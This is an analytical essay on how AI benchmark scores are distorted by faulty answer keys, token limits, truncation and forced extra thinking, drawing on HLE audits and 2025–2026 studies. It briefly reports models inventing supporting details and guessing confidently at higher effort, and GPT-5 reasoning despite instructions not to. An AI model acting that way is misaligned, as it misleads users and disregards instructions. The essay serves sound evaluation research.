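Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in more than 100 subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. Only 24% are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so guessing yields a much lower score than on GPQA.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Experts competed for $500,000 in prizes by submitting questions with answers. Leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, answered each question first, and only questions they failed went to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions, which two rounds of review narrowed to the public exam and a private set.

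As with the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 failed, a question could get into this group because it was faulty as well as because it was hard. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and that nearly all of these stumped the models. That would be about 3,500 questions, or 27% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. The screening would have raised the error rate more than fivefold without adding any errors. Ambiguous questions are also more likely to pass this kind of screening.

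The human reviewers therefore had many errors to find and little time. The original paper on the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reports that reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that 29% (±3.7 points) had answers that conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set. Conflicting evidence doesn't always make an answer wrong, since papers also conflict with each other. Chemistry and biology make up only 18% of the exam, so a 29% error rate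 there would lower a perfect model's overall score by about 5 points.

Phan and colleagues, who created HLE, ran their own check and estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's estimate, if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty.

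The physics questions may be worse. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine the 98 text-only HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong on every attempt in a preliminary run. They blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the grader in four and the model in eight. After they removed the 86 faulty questions, the model's average score over four new attempts was 78.7%, compared with 47.3% before.

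The model's score rose entirely because questions were removed. It averaged about 95 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and 91 out of 116 afterwards. Removing the questions is right if they are faulty, but this way of choosing what to audit favours GPT-5.6 Sol, because nobody checked the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got right and Claude Fable 5 missed. The two models were tied at 47% before the audit, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 3-point lead afterwards may come from that choice.

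The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions unrelated to GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the set can still separate strong models. The 68% isn't directly comparable with scores on the full exam because the questions are different.

### From 8% to 74%

When HLE came out in early 2025, o1 scored 8.0% and GPT-4o 2.7%. GPT-5 reached 25.3% later that year. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

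Early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly because its makers had removed questions that models such as o1 could answer, so o1's 8.0% comes largely from questions it happened to get right on a second try. A model of the same ability that makes different mistakes could score higher. This effect seems to have been small, however, since DeepSeek's R1, which came out after the screening, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, and Claude Sonnet 4, released after the exam, scored 7.8%.

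Tools explain some of the later rise, since a model with web search can look up facts and one that can run code can check its calculations. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with search and code. If tools helped Fable 5.2 twice as much, they would still leave about 50 points of the 66-point rise since o1 unexplained. Some of the gain from tools may not come from reasoning, because an agent could find a published copy of a question with its answer, as agents found the original fixes for SWE-bench Pro. According to Scale Labs, HLE's makers used search-equipped models from OpenAI and Perplexity to find questions that could be answered by searching. They removed these and replaced some from a reserve pool, but search agents have improved a great deal since then.

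The effect of thinking is harder to isolate. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* groups responses by length and finds that accuracy rises with each doubling of length up to 16,384 tokens, then falls. But the models chose how long to think and probably write more on questions they find difficult, so the fall doesn't show that extra thinking made any answer worse. Separating the effect of thinking from the effects of tools and the model itself would require measuring accuracy at several thinking budgets for Fable 5.2, with and without tools, and for an older model.

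Fable 5.2's 74.2% score on HLE also limits how many of the answer keys can be wrong. A model can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake, by luck, or by having seen the key. Unless that happens often, at most about a quarter of the keys can be wrong. If 15% are wrong, which is close to the rate of expert disagreement, Fable 5.2 correctly answers about 87% of the questions with correct keys.

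### When the answer is a fact

One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another defines a random process on a graph and asks for which class of graphs it always settles into a uniform distribution. Somebody who doesn't know the anatomy can think for hours without getting closer to the first answer, while the graph question contains everything needed to answer it. An overall HLE score averages over both kinds of question.

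In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (September 2025), Zhao, Hooi and Ng measured how more thinking affects performance on questions of the first kind. They tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on three sets of factual questions, without web access. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric questions require single facts, while FRAMES questions require combining several. To increase thinking, they raised the effort setting or thinking budget, or used budget forcing with "Wait", depending on the model.

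The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer over 80% of the questions under that instruction, so the researchers tested those two without it. A grading model sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The researchers compared 300 of its decisions with human judgments and found two disagreements.

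Accuracy changed little with more thinking for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy on any of the three sets. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smallest budgets had cut off their reasoning. Doubling the budget again brought no improvement.

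False answers often became more common at higher effort. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. In one example, the model's reasoning began with a guess that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". Made-up supporting details followed, and the reasoning ended "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong.

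Two models gave fewer false answers when they thought longer, mostly because they declined to answer more often. For Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA, 93% of the avoided errors became "I don't know" and the rest became correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the flat accuracy. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers and nothing in the question points to the right one. Let I be the information that the trained model contains about the right answer. A standard result from information theory, Fano's inequality, then gives

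P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For an obscure person's birthday, m is 365. If the training data never included the date, I is zero and the chance of error is at least 88%. This bound is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time. The formula doesn't include the length of the reasoning, because a model that only rereads its own output gains no new information about the birthday. More thinking can still help when the model has the information but hasn't yet retrieved or combined it. The bound also doesn't explain why false answers increase, which depends on how readily the model guesses.

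A later revision of the study added a test in which GPT-5 mini answered questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of false answers by more than 10 percentage points. The same increase in thinking budget can therefore look useful or harmful depending on the tools available. The revision covers only models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising questions they can't answer.

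HLE and GPQA give no credit for declining to answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. If higher effort makes it guess more, its accuracy may rise slightly while its false answers rise much more, and a published accuracy figure doesn't show the increase in false answers. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting correct, false and declined answers together.

### When the answer has to be derived

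CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems from experts in most areas of modern physics. In Artificial Analysis's run of 70 challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% at maximum effort, which suggests the model struggles with long derivations. Ansari and colleagues audited 56 of the challenges. They couldn't see the official answers, so their physicists derived their own.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt | Challenges | Score |
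|---|---|---|
| Published by Artificial Analysis | 70 | 32.3% |
| Original wording, physicists' own answers | 56 | 82.6% |
| Repaired wording, physicists' own answers | 54 | 87.5% |

Most of the rise came before anyone changed a question. The 14 unaudited challenges can't explain it either, because the model would have scored 66% on the full 70 even if it had failed all of them. The remaining difference must come from the answer keys, the grading or the set-up, including the tools that Ansari and colleagues let the model use. Without the official answers, we can't tell how much each contributed.

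The repairs mattered less, but some questions needed them. One was about the energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two spin conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) confirms that models have become good at this kind of work. It contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically do one in a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its conditions so that the original answer wouldn't help. One problem is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published result about black holes in five dimensions. Solving it requires adapting the equations, handling the points where they break down and computing the solution numerically.

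To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, Chandra and colleagues reworded the problems to have numerical answers that are hard to guess. Each agent attempted the set once with web access and once without. All ran at their highest effort setting, could write and run code, and had eight hours for most tasks.

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
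| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems, but the contributors rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. The corrected answers matched Astra's. Such rechecking can only raise a score, since people look for errors where the model disagrees with them. But a model is very unlikely to match a corrected number by luck, so the agreement is strong evidence that Astra was right. The one problem Astra missed, which no model solved, was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the solution involved some play on the wording.

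As far as Chandra and colleagues know, the answers were not online when the agents ran, although some contributors had used AI tools on their problems and may have leaked information that way. Web access made little difference overall. Astra solved three more problems with it than without, but if those were the only three that changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance one time in four. Web access hurt Opus on one problem, where it copied the initial data from a relevant paper although the problem specified different data, a mistake it didn't make without the web. GLM's better result without the web came mostly from a group of linked problems in which one early sign error spoiled the rest.

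The models gave 46 correct answers without web access, which also means they had memorized a good deal of physics. Some problems rely on notation and formulas from particular papers, and Chandra and colleagues say a human could not attempt one of these problems without looking up the paper. Derivation therefore depends on recall too, but unlike in a question about tendons, the recalled material is only the starting point. In the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the published formulas for five dimensions without adapting them to four, and got it wrong.

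GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes on questions that passed Ansari and colleagues' audit. In three of four attempts at one HLE question, it took a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. In another, it found the three correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. More thinking could in principle correct errors like these, since the model already had what it needed.

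Neither physics study varied the thinking budget, so they don't show how much of the success came from long reasoning. Token use varied widely between models, and using more tokens did not mean a better result. With web access, Astra generated about 18,000 tokens in total per problem, and DeepSeek's model generated about 460,000.

Both studies also grade only the final answer, as AIME does. *PHYRD* (2026) tests the derivation as well, by having models derive published results and then extend them to changed conditions. The models' remaining failures on this benchmark include missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of a theory, and algebra errors. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, which have no known final answer to grade against, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them.

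## Model rankings under different token limits

Models differ so much in how long they think that a token limit that barely affects one model's score can severely lower another's. Under a limit of 100,000 tokens on *TheoPhysEval*, for example, most of GPT-6 Astra's runs would probably finish but many of the DeepSeek model's would not, so the gap between their scores would partly reflect how long each model thinks.

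In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) measured how much a token limit can change model rankings. They ran four open-weight models on the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, the 500 in MATH-500 and the 198 in GPQA Diamond, at seven limits that double from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 runs. The models always generated the most likely next token, and a run that reached the limit before giving its final answer scored zero.

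### Which reversals are significant

| Benchmark | Token limit | First | Second | Lead significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | gpt-oss-20b, 48.6% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | gpt-oss-20b, 92.3% | Qwen3-32B, 80.2% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 94.9% | Qwen3-32B, 91.7% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 512 | Llama 3.3 70B, 49.4% | gpt-oss-20b, 30.0% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | gpt-oss-20b, 48.2% | Yes |
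| MATH-500 | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 70.8% | Llama 3.3 70B, 67.1% | No |
| GPQA | 512 | Llama 3.1 8B, 21.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 13.6% | Yes |
| GPQA | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% | gpt-oss-20b, 27.8% | Yes |
| GPQA | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 51.0% | Llama 3.3 70B, 50.0% | No |

The significance column comes from McNemar's test, which ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If only one model solved b questions and only the other solved c, the statistic is

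χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and it must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. On GPQA at 512 tokens, the published figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B alone solved 29 questions and Llama 3.3 70B alone solved 14. That gives 14²/43, or 4.56.

Only GSM8K clearly shows a reversal in model rankings at p < 0.01, although the paper's abstract reports reversals on all three benchmarks at that level. A reversal requires each model to have a significant lead at a different token limit. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B led gpt-oss-20b by 14 points at 256 tokens and trailed it by 17 at 4,096. On MATH-500, Llama 3.3 70B led by 15 points at 1,024 tokens, but gpt-oss-20b's lead at 4,096 could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

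On GPQA, the smallest model scored higher than the largest at 512 tokens but at least 13 points lower at 1,024. The difference at 512 tokens is only just statistically significant, which is weak evidence when the paper makes a dozen such comparisons. Both scores at 512 tokens are also below the 25% expected from random guessing, because so many runs ended without an answer. The ranking at that limit therefore depends more on brevity than on scientific knowledge.

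### Truncation and a biased way to correct for it

Truncation hurt Qwen3-32B most. On GPQA, it reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing 59.7% of the questions, so it could have scored at most 40.3%. The same limit cut off Llama 3.3 70B on just one question.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models on only the questions that all four had finished. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b leads on the full set, but Qwen3-32B leads on this subset with 86.7%, so gpt-oss-20b's lead came from finishing more of its runs.

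This correction has its own bias, because the questions that models finish tend to be the easier ones. Only 71 of the 198 GPQA questions were finished by all four models at 4,096 tokens. gpt-oss-20b got 85.9% of those right, but only about 31% of the other 127. Restricting the comparison to the 71 finished questions therefore removed most of the hard ones.

The correction also favours Qwen3-32B. That model ran out of tokens most often, so it largely determined which questions were kept, and those are the ones it could answer quickly. gpt-oss-20b's lead on the 71 GPQA questions, 85.9% to 64.8%, is convincing because it held despite this bias. Qwen3-32B's lead on MATH-500 is less convincing because the selection of questions could have produced it.

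It is safer to raise the limit until hardly any runs hit it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, did this with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K:

| Token limit | Accuracy | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

With a limit of 512 tokens or more, the score mostly reflects the model's ability. At 256 tokens, it also reflects truncation, which readers can't tell from the 51.6% alone. Verma recommends publishing the share of truncated runs with every score and choosing the limit separately for each model and task.

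This kind of token limit only stops a run. Guedes de Souza and Panisson's prompts didn't mention it, so a response that finished within 512 tokens should have been the same under a limit of 4,096. Yet in 1,193 cases a model finished with a right answer at one limit and a wrong answer at a higher one. A higher limit can't lengthen a response that had already finished, so differences between runs are a likelier explanation than the paper's, which is that longer thinking did harm. Llama 3.1 8B accounts for most of the cases, and it ran on three commercial services. Verma found that changing one component of the software that runs a model altered the text it generated for 39 to 55% of prompts.

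### Newer models and larger limits

These limits are far below what leading models use. The two Llama models, which hold every significant lead at 512 tokens or fewer, are not reasoning models. The reversals might therefore show only that models that write short solutions beat models that write long ones when the limit is too low for long solutions.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, found reversals among six newer models that all reason at length. They used 1,288 problems from AIME 2025, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the contests that feed into AIME. They ran each model with a limit of 256,000 tokens, which in practice constrained none of them. They then worked out the score at lower limits by marking every run longer than the limit as wrong. The score at a limit B is therefore

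G(B) = P(the answer is correct and L ≤ B)

where L is the length of the unlimited run.

| Model | Average tokens, no limit | Accuracy, no limit | Accuracy, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2% (1st) | 7.8% (6th) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% (2nd) | 31.1% (3rd) |
| Hunyuan 3 | 12,384 | 89.6% (3rd) | 35.7% (2nd) |
| Qwen3-Next | 8,619 | 89.4% (4th) | 27.7% (4th) |
| GLM-Air | 12,125 | 89.0% (5th) | 10.6% (5th) |
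| Step-Flash | 13,907 | 87.3% (6th) | 40.9% (1st) |

With no token limit, Qwen3.6-Plus ranks first and Gemini 3 Flash last, but the gap is less than a point and could be noise. With a limit, they swap places, and Gemini 3 Flash leads 90.4% to 55.9% at 16,000 tokens and 91.4% to 80.0% at 32,000. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the highest limit used for published AIME 2024 scores was about 32,000, so a tester using that limit could easily rank these two models in the wrong order for anyone who doesn't need one.

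Zeng and colleagues conclude that models with shorter working hold up better under tight token limits. That is broadly true, but average length can mislead. On MATH-500, Step-Flash averages 4,502 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash averages 2,830, yet at a limit of 2,048 Step-Flash solves 65.0% of the problems and Gemini 3 Flash solves 51.8%. Step-Flash must finish more problems within the limit and use many tokens on the rest. A tester needs the whole distribution of lengths to predict a score under a limit.

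Cutting off finished runs at a token limit may underestimate a model's score, because the model could reason more briefly if told the limit beforehand. But when Zeng and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to think for at most 2,048 tokens, it scored 35.1%, only 4 points more than when they cut off its unlimited runs at that length.

### When the working leaves no room for the answer

In many open models, the reasoning and the final answer share one token limit. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the resulting loss of accuracy by running Qwen models with thinking on and off. On GSM8K with a 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% without thinking and 56.9% with it.

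Nie and colleagues split the lower score into two parts. Let F(b) be the share of runs that finish within b tokens. Then

accuracy = F(b) × accuracy of finished runs + (1 − F(b)) × accuracy of unfinished runs

With thinking on, 37.4% of the runs finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The unfinished runs were marked correct 31.8% of the time because the scoring program took the last number in the text as the answer. Overall accuracy works out to 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 56.9%. If those two accuracies stayed the same, about 91% of the runs would have to finish for thinking to match the 93.1% scored with thinking off. Thinking matched non-thinking at a limit of 2,048 tokens.

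The rule for handling unfinished text can change a model's score. With thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 18.0% on GSM8K in this study and 8.4% in Verma's. Different rules may explain much of that gap.

Harder problems need a higher token limit before thinking improves accuracy. On MATH-500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 68.4% without thinking and 54.8% with it. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 68.6% without thinking and 71.0% with it, a difference too small to be reliable on 500 problems.

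The paper also claims that the penalty grows with model size. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, switching thinking on lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 36 points and the 27-billion-parameter model's by 77. But the smaller model belongs to the Qwen3 generation and the larger one to Qwen3.5. A Qwen3.5 model with only 9 billion parameters lost 78 points, and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion lost 38 on a sample of 120 problems. Generation therefore explains the difference much better than size does. The newer models write longer reasoning, and they look worse than their predecessors under a tight limit.

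Giving the answer its own token allowance removes part of the penalty. Nie and colleagues built a system that first tries each problem without thinking, then thinks about those it couldn't finish. In one version, working and answer shared a limit. In the other, the model got a separate allowance to read its unfinished working and give an answer. On MATH-500, the separate allowance raised the score from 55.0% to 67.2% with 2,048 thinking tokens, but only from 71.8% to 74.0% with 4,096, when fewer runs were unfinished. Budget forcing, as Oladri and colleagues used it, also gives the answer a separate allowance.

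A new training method can appear to help or hurt depending on whether the tester forces an answer at the token limit or lets runs end unfinished. *Settle* (2026) describes a way to train models to stop thinking sooner. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 93.9% to 94.4% when the model had to finish by itself. With a forced answer at the limit, the score fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. Both changes are tiny, but they have opposite signs because the training led more runs to finish and made the answers slightly worse.

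### Budgets granted, requested and spent

A tester can set a token limit and can also instruct the model to think for at most a certain number of tokens, such as 256. The limit, the requested maximum and the number of tokens the model actually generates can differ widely.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared how many thinking tokens models were allowed with how many they used on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. The medium setting allowed 8,192 thinking tokens, with a separate 4,096 for the answer. Average use ranged from 590 thinking tokens (GPT-5.4) to 1,611 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or 7% to 20% of the allowance. Raising the allowance from 1,024 to 8,192 added only 0.5 to 2.1 points, depending on the model.

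With a token limit eight times higher, the models thought for only 342 to 788 more tokens per question. A chart of scores against the limit would therefore give the false impression that eight times as much thinking is nearly useless. The average across questions can also hide a minority on which a model needed more than 1,024 tokens. Only 30 of the roughly 4,300 questions come from AIME, where a higher limit would matter most.

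Asking for no thinking doesn't always work either. Preet and colleagues found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when asked not to, using an average of 1,369 tokens on those questions. Comparing that run with one at a higher setting would not measure the full effect of thinking.

Verma tested budgets requested in the prompt, using GSM8K and two Qwen3 models:

| Thinking tokens requested | Spent by Qwen3-8B | Spent by Qwen3-30B-A3B |
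|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Both models exceeded the small budget and left much of the large one unused. The requests had some effect, but asking Qwen3-8B for four times as much thinking produced only 1.7 times as much. Its accuracy stayed around 90%, but we can't tell from this whether four times as much thinking would help on these problems, since the model never did that much. Other models may follow requests better, especially if their developers trained them to do so.

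Two models can use a similar number of tokens on average under very different token limits. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to think more briefly and compared it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Qwen model scored 62.7% with an average of 1,476 tokens, and Gemini scored 54.4% with 1,586. However, Zeng and colleagues allowed the Qwen model up to 8,192 tokens and asked Gemini to think for at most 2,048. When they gave Gemini 8,192 as well, it scored 88.0% with an average of only 2,581 tokens, and its AIME score rose from 10% to 80%. A higher limit matters most on hard problems, where a model needs far more tokens than its average. Zeng and colleagues report the Gemini run with the higher limit in an appendix and don't claim that their model equals Gemini.

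### Scores that are still rising at the limit

If a token limit only stops runs, raising it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Chance aside, a score measured at one limit is therefore a lower bound on the score the same model and set-up would get at a higher limit. If the score is still rising at the limit, a higher limit would raise it by an unknown amount. This doesn't apply to effort settings or requested budgets, because those change what the model writes.

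*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tests how much of models' ability evaluations miss under the usual token limits. Most of the team works at UK AISI, which tests new models for dangerous capabilities. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the text grew too long for a model to read at once, the model summarised its earlier work and carried on.

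| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in this study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

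The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The average gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems per model, and the gain varied widely between models.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam warrants more caution because models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and got full credit if any was correct. In half of the attempts, models also received feedback on whether each answer was right. The gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. A score that counts any correct submission is closer to pass@k than to pass@1, so it overstates the accuracy a user could rely on.

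This objection doesn't apply to the study's cybersecurity tests. They include 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. An attacker who succeeds will know it, so counting any success is the right measure of the threat. All ten models tested on these challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. To decide this, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

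growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

This gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. A score that rises from 60% to 63% over the last doubling is growing at about 10 points per tenfold increase. Any curve growing at more than 1 point per tenfold increase counted as still improving, so some of these curves may have been nearly flat.

A low limit can also hide progress between generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept gaining from larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations at equal budgets over a wide range and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. They cite work by Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems can act on their own, to support the view that a curve still rising at the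 limit shows only part of what a model can do.

A safety assessment depends partly on who might use the model. If a model fails to complete a cyberattack within one million tokens, that is some reassurance about an attacker with little money, but much less about a government that can pay for a hundred million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure performance at both low and high token limits.

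However, hitting the limit doesn't prove that more tokens would have helped. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) examined two unnamed models on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. One used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, while the other usually gave up long before the limit. Yet when the study simulated a range of lower limits, both models' success rates hardly changed, so the first model had apparently spent much of its budget without getting closer to a solution. A flat curve of success rate against token limit doesn't prove that a model has reached its maximum ability either. McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits, caps on the number of steps and poor handling of long texts can all flatten the curve, and a different set-up might make it rise again.

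## What happens when models are made to think longer

Raising a token limit lets runs that were cut off finish, but it doesn't change runs that ended on their own. To test whether a model does better when it thinks past its usual stopping point, testers have to make it think longer. They can prevent it from stopping during the run, ask for more thinking in the prompt, or select a higher effort setting. Several studies report "overthinking", where accuracy falls once the thinking passes a certain length, but the evidence depends heavily on which of these methods the testers used.

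### Blocking the stop

In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues tested budget forcing by replacing the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait" two, four or six times before letting the model answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at six replacements, and replacing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

They also compared different insertions, blocking the marker twice in each case:

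| Inserted text | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

When the program inserted "Wait", the model answered one more AIME problem and four more GPQA questions correctly, gains that could easily be chance. The largest change on any test, in number of questions, came when the program blocked the end-of-thinking marker and inserted nothing: the model solved 14 fewer MATH-500 problems.

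*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a new token trained to make the model continue thinking. The new token raised accuracy more than "Wait" did where "Wait" already helped, but gave no significant benefit where "Wait" didn't. This suggests that a better token helps only when the model can benefit from thinking longer.

### A rise, then a fall

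In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made three small models think for much longer on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on R1's outputs. In every case accuracy rose and then fell. The smallest model's GSM8K score rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then dropped to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. GSM8K has enough questions that chance can't explain a 17-point fall.

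However, each of these curves combines two interventions. Ghosal and colleagues capped the model's thinking to get less than it would do by itself, and inserted "Wait" to get more. At least part of the rise therefore comes from no longer cutting the thinking short, while the fall comes from keeping the model going past the point where it would have stopped, in this case for about 16,000 tokens on grade-school word problems.

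Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the rise is an illusion. In their simplified model, an answer is a number, and the model's answers scatter around some typical value at a distance d from the right one. The reward is highest at the right answer and falls away in a bell curve. If S is the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve, then

expected reward = exp(−d² / 2S) / √(2πS)

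This rises with S until S = d² and then falls. When the typical answer is wrong, some scatter helps because a few answers land near the right one, but too much scatter puts most of them far from it. If the typical answer is already right, d is zero and any increase in scatter makes the result worse. Ghosal and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers varied more after each "Wait", with a steep increase at the end.

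A wider scatter of answers explains the fall in accuracy better than the rise. GSM8K gives no credit for close answers, and a model that is already right 82% of the time has little to gain from varying its answers more. A simpler explanation for the rise is that loosening the cap let the model finish thinking that had been cut off.

One recommended alternative is to spend the tokens on several independent attempts and take a plurality vote, which beat forced continuation by up to about 20%. But this comparison is biased towards voting, because forced continuation lowered accuracy at the larger budgets.

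### A peak at 12,000 tokens?

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report a similar peak for two 32-billion-parameter models, s1-32B and a model trained on R1's outputs. They tested the models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, using budget forcing to hold the thinking at lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Thinking tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
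| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

After 12,000 tokens, R1-32B's score falls by about half a problem and s1-32B's by about one problem. The standard error of each score is about 6.4 points. Pairing the results by problem reduces the error in the difference, but no statistical test could distinguish a net change of one problem from chance. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless call R1-32B's fall significant, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points.

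Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports 55.8% accuracy on 60 problems, which is 33.5 correct answers, but the deterministic runs it describes should give a whole number. From 12,000 tokens onwards, it lists 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong as the budget grew. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers on a 60-problem test, but the accuracy figures show a loss of half an answer.

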